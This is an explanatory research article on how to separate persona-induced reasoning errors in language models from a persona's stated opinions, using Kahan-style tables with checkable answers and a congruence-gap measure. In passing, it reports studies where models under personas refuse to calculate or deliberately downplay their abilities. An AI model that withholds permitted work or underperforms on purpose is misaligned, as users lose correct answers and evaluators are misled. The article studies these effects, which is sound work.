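# Using problems with checkable answers to tell a persona's opinions from persona-induced reasoning errors in language models

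## Why a persona's stated opinions cannot show biased reasoning

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. An instruction such as "You are a lifelong Democrat" changes which continuations are likely, so the model answers roughly as such a character might. Researchers call the assigned identity a persona, and they use personas to pilot surveys, simulate voters and give trainee teachers artificial pupils to practise on.

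A persona changes the opinions a model states, which is usually why someone assigned it. It may also change how well the model reasons. For example, a model playing a Democrat might misread a table of figures more often when the figures favour the Republican side. Psychologists have long studied this tendency in people as motivated reasoning. A model's opinions cannot reveal it, because an opinion has no correct answer to measure errors against. Researchers can measure such errors by giving the model problems with known answers.

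### Assigning a persona

Researchers usually write the persona into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 personas this way, including a lifelong Republican, a religious person and a physically disabled person. One of their templates began with "You are" and the persona, then added, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." They tried ten templates and kept three under which the model could correctly report its assigned attributes. They measured losses of accuracy against a neutral persona, "Human", whose accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the same model on the same problems with no persona.

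The wording of that template matters because an instruction to mirror a character's abilities is also an instruction to make the character's mistakes, so a wrong answer may only show that the model followed the instruction. Other researchers word the instruction differently. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) sampled 47 papers and sorted their prompts into nine types. The prompts assign the role directly ("You are"), in the third person ("Think of"), or through a mock interview in which the character has already stated a race or gender. They signal the group with a title and surname, a plain description, or a labelled field like those in survey data. In tests on five models, the interview format and the surnames brought survey answers closer to those of the real groups. Two studies of "the Hispanic persona" may therefore have run rather different experiments.

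A persona also differs from an identity that the prompt attributes to the user. "You are a conservative" gives the model a role, while "I am a conservative" describes the user. If a model leans to the right after the second prompt, it is accommodating the user, which is called sycophancy. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) compared the two forms on 418 statements from German voting-advice questionnaires, using leading members of parliament as the identities. They expected the models to keep more of their default positions under "I am" than under "You are", but found no notable difference. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

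In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) more carefully separated the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion. They had 13 models comment on short news events built around 450 policy dilemmas. The prompts included a label for the user's political identity, an opinion from the user, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The identity label alone shifted all 13 models' comments toward the side it implied. Models whose comments shifted more with a label tended to shift less with a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76).

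Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a political persona. In three of the five, the persona explained between 21 and 25% of the variation in stance, more than either user signal did. It explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's signals moved the model from its starting point. The persona therefore mostly set the model's starting stance, and information about the user shifted it from there. An experiment that puts both into one prompt measures their combined effect. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because the automated scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63 on a sample of 100 responses). A comment on a policy dilemma can lean left or right but cannot be incorrect, so the experiment measures stance and does not test reasoning.

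### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The usual definition of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which takes motivation to mean "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and pick the beliefs and strategies that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want one particular conclusion and pick those most likely to produce it. For example, people who want to believe they will do well at university may recall their past successes more readily than their failures. Kunda thought people could reach the conclusion they wanted only if they could build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

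Critics had objected since the 1970s that prior beliefs could explain all findings of motivated reasoning without any motive. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking may already have thought smoking was safer. Kunda's best reply was an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference. The objection is stronger for a persona, because the instruction to adopt one gives the model both the character's prior beliefs and the character's loyalties.

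One experiment in Kunda's review used something much like a persona instruction. Subjects estimated the likelihood that a car was green, knowing the base rate (the prior probability of a green car). People tend to ignore base rates in such problems, but subjects who answered as though they were the green car company's lawyer did use the base rate, and gave considerably lower estimates when it was low. Kunda pointed out that the role might have made them think harder but not one-sidedly. She wrote that to settle this, researchers would have to show that people with the same goal use a rule when it helps their side and drop it when it hurts. Persona experiments can test this by varying which side the correct answer favours.

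Here, "motivated" reasoning means that a language model treats evidence differently depending on whether the conclusion suits its assigned identity. The term describes a pattern in the model's answers and, unlike in ordinary use, doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Kunda also left aside the question of how motives exist in the mind.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested how Kunda's two goals affect models with no persona. They gave ten models the materials of four political studies, including cues meant to encourage either accuracy or party loyalty, and compared the models' average support for each policy with the human averages. No model followed the human pattern closely, and several answered too rarely to be scored on every study. These results are a good reason not to use the models in place of human subjects, but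 they don't show whether the models reasoned better or worse than people, because support for oil drilling on a seven-point scale has no correct value.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

Suppose someone instructs a model, "You are a lifelong Republican", and asks it whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduces crime. It answers no. That answer is equally consistent with a model playing the character, predicting a typical Republican's reply, or going over what it had learned about gun laws and discounting every study that found a reduction. Asking for reasons does not help much, because the character would have reasons too. Nobody can mark the answer wrong either, because the instruction asked for a Republican's view. Giving the model a study first changes little if it is still asked for its opinion, since a person with a firm prior belief can read one contrary study correctly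 and keep the belief.

At least four things could have produced that "no".

**Opinion reproduction**, in which the model states the character's view without using the evidence, should be the default suspicion because models do it very strongly. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's answers. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer for a given profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the matched individual's answers. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. On a gun law, that attribute would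 presumably be the party label, so we should expect a wide gap between Republican and Democratic personas even if no reasoning takes place.

In imitated incompetence, the model gets a problem wrong because it portrays the character as unable to solve it. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, ran 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 played a child between one and six years old. In one task, a parent shows the child a candy box, reveals that it holds pencils, closes it, and asks what the child's twin sister will think is inside. Older simulated children answered correctly more often. For GPT-4 this looks like hidden ability, since it solved 90% of such tasks in earlier work that the researchers cite. GPT-3.5-turbo solved only 35% there, so its failures as a toddler are weaker evidence of hidden ability.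 Milička and colleagues attribute the agency to the simulated character rather than the model.

Models do not reliably keep up this kind of pretence. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulated students, playing a weak student is difficult because the model must suppress knowledge it has. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils in which human annotators had found departures from the pupil's assigned knowledge. In 37 to 67% of these departures, depending on the lesson, the pupil knew or did something it should not have been able to. Because the study included only conversations with at least one departure, these figures do not give the overall rate of such slips. They do mean that nobody can assume in advance how much a persona will lower a model's competence.

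Almost any addition to a prompt, even an irrelevant one, can shift a model's answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models a name or a favourite colour and tested them on 27 tasks with verifiable answers. These details changed accuracy significantly on 14 to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points. The measure uses the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which makes the effect look larger than it typically is, but a regression across all the tasks also found an average loss. If "Your favorite color is green" can lower a model's accuracy in mathematics, a loss under "You are a lifelong Republican" may have nothing to do with the persona's politics.

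A related problem is that a persona effect found with one prompt template may depend partly on that template's wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much changing each of 57 persona attributes on its own moved a model's preference between two answers. They then reworded the prompts. In all six models they tested this way, effects re-estimated with the new wording predicted answers to new questions better than the original estimates did. The original estimates often lost less accuracy when only the worked examples in the prompt changed.

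**Distorted use of evidence** means that the model takes in the figures or the argument, but the identity changes how it uses them. Only this explanation counts as motivated reasoning. Kunda's review describes the classic human example, an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a reason to dislike a finding about caffeine still recognised which parts of the research were stronger, but gave them less credit than other readers did. People who distort evidence in this way still respond to it, so the distortion is harder to spot than a fixed opinion.

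### What a checkable answer adds

A problem has a ground truth when its correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Survey data do not provide one. Researchers can use a real respondent's answers or a party's official positions to check how well the model portrayed a character, but an accurate portrayal of a mistaken person reproduces that person's mistakes. With a ground truth, researchers can count the errors a persona adds to the baseline and see which side those errors favour.

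Some tasks have firmer answer keys than others. Arithmetic determines what a table of results from an invented gun-law study shows, and logic determines whether an argument is valid, however unbelievable its conclusion. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the correct answer when a problem states all the probabilities involved. Exam questions in subjects such as chemistry or law have an official key and usually have nothing to do with the persona's politics or religion. For news headlines and political claims, researchers rely on fact-checkers' verdicts, which partisans may dispute. In all of these tasks, refusals should be counted separately. Many studies score them as errors, but a refusal doesn't show how the model would have reasoned.

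A problem is congruent when its correct answer fits what the persona's group is expected to believe, and incongruent when it conflicts with it. Each explanation implies its own pattern of accuracy relative to the baseline:

| Explanation | Congruent problems | Incongruent problems | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reproduction | Same or higher | Lower | The answer stays put when the evidence changes |
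| Imitated incompetence | Lower | Lower | Errors follow what the character supposedly cannot do |
| Irrelevant wording | Either direction | Either direction | A name, a colour or a rewording has a similar effect |
| Distorted use of evidence | Same or higher | Lower | The answer responds to evidence, but less when it is unwelcome |

A persona that repeats its side's opinions and one that distorts the evidence produce the same accuracy scores. A Republican persona that ignores the table and states the party view will do well when the table favours that view and badly when it does not, just like one that reads the table selectively. Imitated incompetence can also produce these scores if the model portrays the character as ignorant only about certain topics, for example a religious person who is good at arithmetic but knows nothing about evolution. Checking answers against a key therefore reveals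 the errors but not their cause. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the task too, for instance by removing the evidence, or by asking the persona what the figures show before asking what it concludes from them.

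## Crossing the persona's identity with the correct answer

Experiments that vary which side a correct answer favours without changing how hard the problem is usually follow the design of *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). In it, Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the results meant. The numbers were the same for everyone, but for some people the study concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and for others a cream for skin rashes.

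Kahan and colleagues wanted to know why Americans keep disagreeing about matters such as gun control and climate change despite plenty of evidence. If people disagree because they misunderstand the evidence, those who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues suspected instead that people were protecting their standing in their own group. One voter's mistake about gun control has no effect on crime, but a voter who disagrees with friends about it may lose standing with them. If people are protecting their standing, those who are good with numbers might use that skill to defend their group's position, and so disagree more.

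### Why the raw counts mislead

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, print the numbers from the original experiment. One version of the gun table looked like this:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

The task is to decide whether crime was more likely to decrease or to increase in cities with the ban than in cities without it. The two groups differ in size, so the reader has to compare proportions rather than counts. Among cities with the ban, crime increased in 223 and decreased in 75, so it decreased in 25.2% of them. Among cities without the ban, crime increased in 107 and decreased in 21, so it decreased in 16.4% of them. Crime was more likely to decrease in cities with the ban, so the correct answer is the one supporters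 of gun control would favor.

Most people take a shortcut. Some compare 223 with 75 in the top row and conclude that the ban made crime worse. They ignore the cities without a ban, where crime rose in an even larger share. Others compare 223 with 107 in the left column, ignoring that the table contains more than twice as many cities with the ban as without it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

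Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer. In the swapped table, crime decreased in 74.8% of the cities with the ban and 83.6% of the others, so cities with the ban were more likely to see an increase. The arithmetic is just as hard and the shortcuts still give the wrong answer, but the correct answer now suits opponents of gun control. The skin-cream table also came in two versions, with the headings "Rash got better" and "Rash got worse" swapped. Each person saw only one of the four tables.

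The ground truth here is a fact about the table. Cities choose their own gun laws, so a careful reader could accept the percentages and still doubt that the ban caused anything. The question therefore has to ask about the comparison in the table and name the comparison group. In a bachelor's thesis, *Drawing Conclusions from Politically Charged Information*, Karlsson (2019) asked 280 American adults whether cities with a ban "were more likely to have" a decrease or an increase in crime, without adding "than cities without bans". A reader could take the second option to mean that an increase was more likely than a decrease, in which case the top row alone gives the answer. A language model could read it the same way and be marked wrong.

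### What the human partisans got wrong

Across the four tables, 59% of people chose the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues also gave a nine-question test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers together with a readiness to use it. On the skin-cream tables, only 48% of the people in the top half on this test answered correctly, compared with 75% of roughly the top tenth. On the gun tables, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly.

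Political outlook, a combined measure of party and ideology, made no meaningful difference on the skin-cream tables. On the gun tables, liberal Democrats did better when crime had decreased under the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when it had increased. Using a regression model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that people had an advantage on tables that fit their politics of 25 percentage points (±10) if they had three correct answers on the numeracy test, and 45 points (±14) if they had seven.

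The extra 20 points came almost entirely from congenial tables. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to read the "crime increased" table correctly, and the difference for liberals reading the "crime decreased" table was 32 points. On uncongenial tables, the differences were 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate partisans stopped at the shortcut when it gave an answer they liked and did the full calculation when it did not.

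They used the same figures to argue that people were not simply stating their party's view. Stating a view takes no numeracy, so if people had only been doing that, less numerate partisans should have done as well as numerate ones on the congenial tables, but they did much worse. This argument is also useful for personas because it separates two explanations that can produce identical accuracy scores.

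The 20-point difference, usually called "motivated numeracy", is the best-known part of the experiment. It was always the less certain part, with a margin of error of ±16 points.

### What the replications found

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people read congenial tables more accurately. Most have failed to find that numeracy makes this worse.

The best of these studies is Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Defenders of Kahan's result had blamed earlier failures to replicate it on small convenience samples, so they used a probability sample of 2,355 Americans and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the numbers from the original tables but added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation to the original topic of gun control.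 People were 9.3 points more accurate on congenial tables, where the correct answer suited their politics. Accuracy rose with numeracy at practically the same rate on congenial tables (a regression coefficient of 0.111) and uncongenial ones (0.110). On gun control, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate on congenial tables, compared with 2 points for people above it, though the difference between the two groups was not significant.

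Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, had already found that numeracy helped on both kinds of problem. They gave 1,202 people recruited online six tables each, two suiting liberals, two suiting conservatives and two with no political content. The tables came in easy, intermediate and difficult versions. People did better on congenial tables, and neither numeracy nor easier numbers reduced that advantage. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, through an oversight, reading along the top row always gave the correct answer. In their difficult skin-cream table, 25 users got better and 7 got worse, against 32 and 18 non-users, so the cream looks good both from the top row and from the proportions who got better (78% against 64%). Kahan's explanation needs a shortcut that misleads, so this experiment is a weak test of it. Laziness can't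 explain why people still made more errors on uncongenial tables, though, because an easy shortcut would have given them the right answer.

Other experiments point the same way on numeracy:

- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, reproduced the advantage on congenial tables with 746 Western Europeans and the topic of immigration, but numerate people were no more polarised.
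- Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants in 2021 and, as Yu and Opfer report, found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy.

The advantage on congenial tables does not always appear either. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people reading tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Karlsson found none on guns or climate policy, though the sample was small and the wording of the options may have made the result less clear.

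It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from party loyalty and how much from prior beliefs about the topic. Stagnaro and colleagues asked for people's positions beforehand. After controlling for these, they found that an answer that suited a person's party still gave an advantage of 8.1 points, and an answer that agreed with the person's prior belief added a further 6.1. Yu and Opfer, with 1,000 online participants, found no motivated numeracy by party. In an unplanned analysis, they did find it by prior attitude, even on the skin-cream tables, where party loyalty has no role. I would not rely very heavily on that result, because people were right on those tables 37% of the time when the data agreed with their expectations and 61% when the data disagreed, the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting their beliefs.

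The human results therefore suggest that a model that imitates partisans well should probably do somewhat better, by perhaps 10 to 20 points, on tables whose correct answer fits the persona's politics. There is no good reason to expect more capable models to show a larger bias.

### The congruence gap and the general accuracy loss

A researcher can run the experiment on a language model by replacing the human partisans with personas. The same model can then answer every table as a liberal, as a conservative and with no persona, so any systematic difference between these runs comes from the instruction. This is an advantage over the human experiment, where nobody can assign people to a party at random, so Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, education and much else.

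Dash and colleagues published a study of personas and motivated reasoning in 2025. It is not examined here, but Pate and colleagues cite it as reporting that assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender affect task outcomes.

Let A(p,d) be the accuracy of persona p when the data favour side d, with L for left and R for right. A(L,R), for example, is the share of tables favouring the right that the liberal persona reads correctly. The congruence gap is the average advantage of congruent tables over incongruent ones:

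**Congruence gap = ½[(A(L,L) − A(L,R)) + (A(R,R) − A(R,L))]**

The general accuracy loss compares the average of all four cells with the no-persona baseline:

**General accuracy loss = baseline − ¼[A(L,L) + A(L,R) + A(R,R) + A(R,L)]**

Here are three invented results for a model whose baseline is 90%:

| Invented result | A(L,L) | A(L,R) | A(R,R) | A(R,L) | Congruence gap | General accuracy loss |
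|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally poor everywhere | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Errors on incongruent tables only | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Always right or always wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 40 points |

In the first row, the gap is ½[(60 − 60) + (60 − 60)] = 0 and the loss is 90 − 60 = 30. Both personas make the model worse at reading tables, whether or not the correct answer suits their politics. In the second row, the gap is ½[(90 − 60) + (90 − 60)] = 30. The four cells average 75%, so the loss is 15 points, which is the average of no loss on congruent tables and a 30-point loss on incongruent ones. In the last row, the gap is 100 and the cells average 50%, so the loss is 40 points, even though both personas score above the baseline when the correct answer suits their politics. A study should therefore report the four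 cells alongside any summary.

The formula also works on human data. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) replaced the gun control question. They asked British participants whether easier rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism and compared people at its two ends. On first seeing the table, low scorers were right 70.5% of the time when extremism had decreased and 52.3% when it had increased. High scorers were right 53.7% of the time when it had increased and 30.6% when it had decreased. The congruence gap is ½[(70.5 − 52.3) + (53.7 − 30.6)], or about 21 points. These four figures come from only 165 people, so the estimate is rough. Low scorers were also about 19 points more accurate overall, but this doesn't affect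 the gap because the formula compares each group only with itself.

Kahan and colleagues compared people of opposite outlooks looking at the same table, whereas the formula compares the same persona on opposite tables. The two comparisons give the same number when averaged over both tables, because each adds the congruent cells and subtracts the incongruent ones. The 25 and 45 points that Kahan and colleagues found are therefore, in effect, congruence gaps.

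People in the human experiments are close to guessing on these tables, but a current model without a persona should make few mistakes on two divisions and a comparison. With baseline accuracy near 100%, a persona has almost no room to improve on congruent tables, so nearly all of any gap in accuracy between congruent and incongruent tables has to come from errors on the incongruent ones. The general accuracy loss will then be about half the gap. Researchers who want to see improvement as well as loss will need harder problems.

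### Why a fixed political lean cancels out

Pate and colleagues note that language models tend to lean left even without a persona. If a model is more likely to accept data favouring the left whatever its persona, a researcher who tested only a liberal persona would mistake this tendency for an effect of the persona.

Let the lean add s points to accuracy whenever the data favour the left and subtract s points whenever they favour the right. Let g be the true congruence gap, so that congruence adds g/2 and incongruence subtracts g/2. Each persona may also have its own average accuracy, m(L) or m(R). The four cells are then:

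- A(L,L) = m(L) + s + g/2
- A(L,R) = m(L) − s − g/2
- A(R,R) = m(R) − s + g/2
- A(R,L) = m(R) + s − g/2

The difference between congruent and incongruent tables is 2s + g for the liberal persona and −2s + g for the conservative persona. The average of the two differences is g, which depends on neither the lean nor the personas' average accuracies.

For example, suppose the true gap is 20 points, with 80% accuracy on congruent tables and 60% on incongruent ones, and the model also has a lean that adds 10 points on tables favouring the left and subtracts 10 on tables favouring the right. The liberal persona then scores 90% and 50%, while the conservative persona scores 70% on both. The formula recovers the true gap, ½(40 + 0) = 20, whereas the separate gaps make the liberal persona seem badly biased and the conservative one perfectly fair. Testing the model without a persona helps confirm this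 reading, because it should show the same lean, with accuracy 20 points higher on tables favouring the left. If it doesn't, the liberal persona probably is more biased than the conservative one, and the average hides a difference worth reporting.

The lean cancels out fully only if it is equally strong under both personas and accuracy can shift by its full amount. With a lean of 25 points in the same example, the liberal persona would need to score 105% on congruent tables. Since it can't exceed 100%, the calculated gap falls to 17.5 points. The baseline must also include equal numbers of tables favouring each side. Otherwise the model's lean raises or lowers the baseline and is counted as part of the general accuracy loss.

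### Why a large gap does not prove distorted reasoning

The gap reaches its maximum of 100 points when the model only reproduces the persona's opinion, as in the last row of the invented results. The liberal persona always answers that the ban reduces crime, the conservative persona always answers that it increases crime, and neither uses the table.

Smaller gaps have the same problem. Suppose a persona states its side's opinion on 30% of tables and reads the other 70% as accurately as the baseline model, at 90%. It will score 30 + 63 = 93% on congruent tables and 63% on incongruent ones, a gap of 30 points. A persona that reads congruent tables normally but misreads incongruent ones more often, scoring 90% and 60%, has the same gap. Their overall accuracy differs by only 3 points. With 100 different tables in each cell, the margin of error on the gap alone is about ±8 points, so an experiment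 of that size is too small to tell the two apart from their scores.

Refusals can also produce a gap. If a study counts refusals as errors, a persona that refuses 30% of incongruent tables and gets 90% of the rest right will score 63% on incongruent tables overall.

Varying the tables is more informative than adding more of the same kind. Kahan's argument about less numerate partisans also applies to personas if the researcher varies difficulty, since a persona that only states opinions will be right on congruent tables however hard they are. If its congruent accuracy falls as the tables get harder, it must be using the numbers at least some of the time. The researcher can also vary how strongly the data support one conclusion. A table with decreases in 25% of cities with the ban and 16% of those without it is easy to misread, while one with 95% and 10% is not. A persona that only states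 a fixed opinion will give the same answer to both tables. A persona that discounts unwelcome evidence should eventually accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only when the evidence is stronger than it would need for a welcome one.

Another comparison uses tables whose top row gives the correct answer. If a persona errs on incongruent tables because it stops at the top row when it likes the result, those errors should disappear, whereas errors from reproducing an opinion should continue. Baker and colleagues accidentally used such tables, and their human participants still made partisan errors.

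Gustafsson and colleagues tried two ways of making the calculation easier. A text explaining the steps and giving the resulting percentages reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table itself reduced it substantially. Apparently many people were willing to accept an unwelcome answer once it was easy to see. If a persona still gives the wrong answer when the table includes the percentages, the error is not in the arithmetic. Scoring a model's own calculated percentages separately from its conclusion can similarly show whether the arithmetic was wrong.

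Even an answer that responds to the data may have an explanation other than a reasoning error. Baker and colleagues point out that people may answer "what is true?" when asked "what do these data show?" People may also see the correct answer and deliberately give another, or lack practice in setting their beliefs aside. These possibilities are a greater concern with a persona, because the model may take an instruction to be a lifelong Republican as an instruction to answer as a Republican would. The prompt should at least state that the question is only about this table, and the researcher should also ask each persona for its opinion without a table to find out what it would have answered anyway.

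### Controls

**Neutral labels.** Putting skin-cream labels on the same numbers shows whether a persona has trouble with tables in general. If a ten-year-old persona's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on both the gun table and the skin-cream table, it is probably imitating a child's arithmetic. If a conservative persona's accuracy falls on only one version of the gun table, the political content affects its accuracy. A researcher can also calculate a congruence gap for the neutral tables, arbitrarily treating "rash got better" as the left's side. This gap should be close to zero, and the researcher can subtract it from the gap on the gun tables.

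Labels meant to be neutral can still carry expectations. When Yu and Opfer asked people about skin cream, 57% leaned towards expecting a new cream to increase rashes and 38% leaned the other way. Gustafsson and colleagues unexpectedly found that ideology affected accuracy on their skin-cream table, though they report the direction inconsistently. A persona might also bring its own associations, for example if a model portrays religious people as suspicious of new medicines. Asking the persona beforehand what it expects is an easy check, and using several neutral topics is safer than using one.

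**Reversed tables.** Some conclusions are easier to reach than others, whatever a person's politics. In the original experiment, a person of average outlook and numeracy was 26 points (±12) more likely to be right when crime had increased under the ban than when it had decreased. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this and suggested that many people on both sides expected the ban to fail. In Yu and Opfer's experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high when crime had increased as when it had decreased. An experiment using only the "crime increased" table would have led to opposite conclusions about its difficulty in the two samples. Maguire and colleagues found large differences of this kind on some COVID-19 tables, with no partisan difference.

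Kahan and colleagues reversed the table's columns, and Stagnaro and colleagues reversed its rows. For a model, it makes sense to do both and also to swap the order of the answer options, because a tendency to choose option A would otherwise look like a preference for one political conclusion. Each table should go into a fresh conversation, because a model that has just seen the same numbers with opposite headings can easily infer the purpose of the test. Karlsson suspected that people also became harder to bias after a first political table.

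The two versions of the table should also have identical wording apart from the swapped headings. A "gun safety law" and a "gun ban" could describe the same policy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how far a model's stated position moves when only the politically contested terms change. For Mistral Large, the shift was about one point on a five-point scale in multiple-choice answers and 0.8 points in free text. These are shifts in opinion rather than errors, but changing the wording between the two versions of the table could create a gap in the same way.

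**Invented topics.** A model has learned what each side believes about gun control and what research has found. Asking about an invented law instead removes most prior beliefs, but it also removes the persona's reason to care. The researcher can restore that reason by adding one sentence on which party supports the law and which opposes it. If a gap appears only after that sentence is added, it comes from party loyalty rather than beliefs about the subject.

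Such a cue might work if models imitate people, because in a 2003 experiment by Cohen that Karlsson describes, liberals supported a harsh welfare programme and conservatives supported an expensive one when their own party endorsed it. An invented topic doesn't rule out opinion reproduction, since a persona could ignore the table and assume that its party's law works. The researcher still has to vary the strength of the evidence.

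**Memorisation.** The gun-control experiment is famous, so a model's training data may well include its wording, numbers and results. The model could then have memorised that 223, 75, 107 and 21 form a trick question with a known answer, which would inflate the baseline. It could also make its persona misread the table because the experiment reported that partisans do. That error would look just like motivated reasoning, but the model would only be reproducing a finding about people.

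New numbers would help, but their proportions need to change too. Gustafsson and colleagues used 181, 61, 87 and 17, which changes every cell but barely changes the percentages (74.8% against 83.7%). This was sensible for comparing human groups. For a model, it would be better to generate many tables with different proportions, some with misleading shortcuts and some without, and to run the original alongside them. If the congruence gap is large on the original table and small on the others, the model probably learned the persona's mistakes from the literature.

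## Accuracy under personas on problems unrelated to identity

The skin-cream tables test whether a persona has trouble with one kind of table. Exam questions in mathematics, science and programming test for such trouble across a much wider range of reasoning. No answer to a chemistry question suits Republicans better than Democrats, so a persona has no favoured conclusion to reason towards. Researchers can therefore measure only the general accuracy loss on such questions, not a congruence gap.

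If a persona lowers accuracy on problems unrelated to identity, the cause has to be something other than motivated reasoning. The model may be portraying a character who knows no chemistry, it may refuse to answer, or the added words may interfere with its reasoning. The size of this loss also helps in interpreting the political experiments. If a Republican persona makes ten extra errors per hundred questions in every subject, it will probably make about that many on gun-control tables too, for reasons unrelated to gun control.

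This control depends on the choice of questions. A biology exam, for example, may include questions about evolution, on which some religious groups have a view. Stereotypes can also link an identity to a subject without favouring any answer. A model that portrays religious people as bad at physics will get physics questions wrong when given a religious persona, but its errors won't favour any particular conclusion, so they aren't motivated reasoning.

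### Large losses in 2023

Gupta and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind. They used 24 datasets with about 4,200 questions in total. Twenty-two came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from abstract algebra to law. The other two covered reasoning about sports and short programming tasks in Python. Most of the datasets have no connection with anyone's identity, though a few, such as those on moral scenarios and on government and politics, are not neutral.

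Only the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was tested with all 19 personas and all three instructions. Each instruction was run three times, so each persona's score on a dataset is an average of nine runs. The other three models (a later ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70b) were tested with 12 personas and one instruction, in a single run.

With the June model, the physically disabled and religious personas were on average at least 35% less accurate than the neutral "Human" persona. These drops are relative, so a model that is right 60% of the time would fall to 39%. The worst single results were a 64% drop in world history for the disabled persona and a 69% drop in college chemistry for the religious one. The personas of a man, a woman and a Caucasian person showed no significant overall drop. Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas did significantly worse than "Human" on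 at least one dataset, but that threshold is easy to meet with 24 datasets. The disabled, religious and atheist personas are more informative because they did significantly worse on at least 83% of the datasets.

Political personas lost accuracy on questions with no political content. The Trump supporter solved 49% fewer programming tasks than the Obama supporter and did 27% worse in college physics. The lifelong Republican did 14% worse than the lifelong Democrat in programming and 17% worse in law. Someone who tested these personas only on political questions could easily have attributed their errors to politics, even though the same personas also made errors in Python.

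Among the other models, the later ChatGPT-3.5 did significantly worse under all 12 personas, Llama-2 under 10, and GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four, under 5. All four are now several generations old, so their results are mainly useful for showing what can go wrong.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes embedded in the models. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disabled people were worse at mathematics, yet when given a disabled persona it declined to calculate because of the disability. But all three instructions also invited this kind of acting. One told the model to mirror the persona's abilities, another to answer in strict accordance with the nature of the identity, and the third to stay true to the role's characteristics and attributes. Both explanations can be right, because a model told to portray a persona can rely on a stereotype to do so. The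 wording clearly mattered, since the disabled persona's average loss was 53% under the worst instruction and 40% across all three.

Gupta and colleagues also combined identities, for example into a physically disabled religious person. This persona did better than either the disabled or the religious persona alone. If the model simply reduced its ability for each attribute, the combined persona should have done worst of all. The researchers suggest that each half of the description offsets the other on questions where only one of them would have caused an error.

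### Instructions that failed and a profession that helped

Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the losses by adding to the third instruction. They compared a disabled persona with an able-bodied one in four subjects, and a religious persona with an atheist one in another four. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy from the able-bodied persona to the disabled one and from the atheist persona to the religious one, each averaged equally over its four subjects.

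| Addition to the instruction | Disabled, compared with able-bodied | Religious, compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
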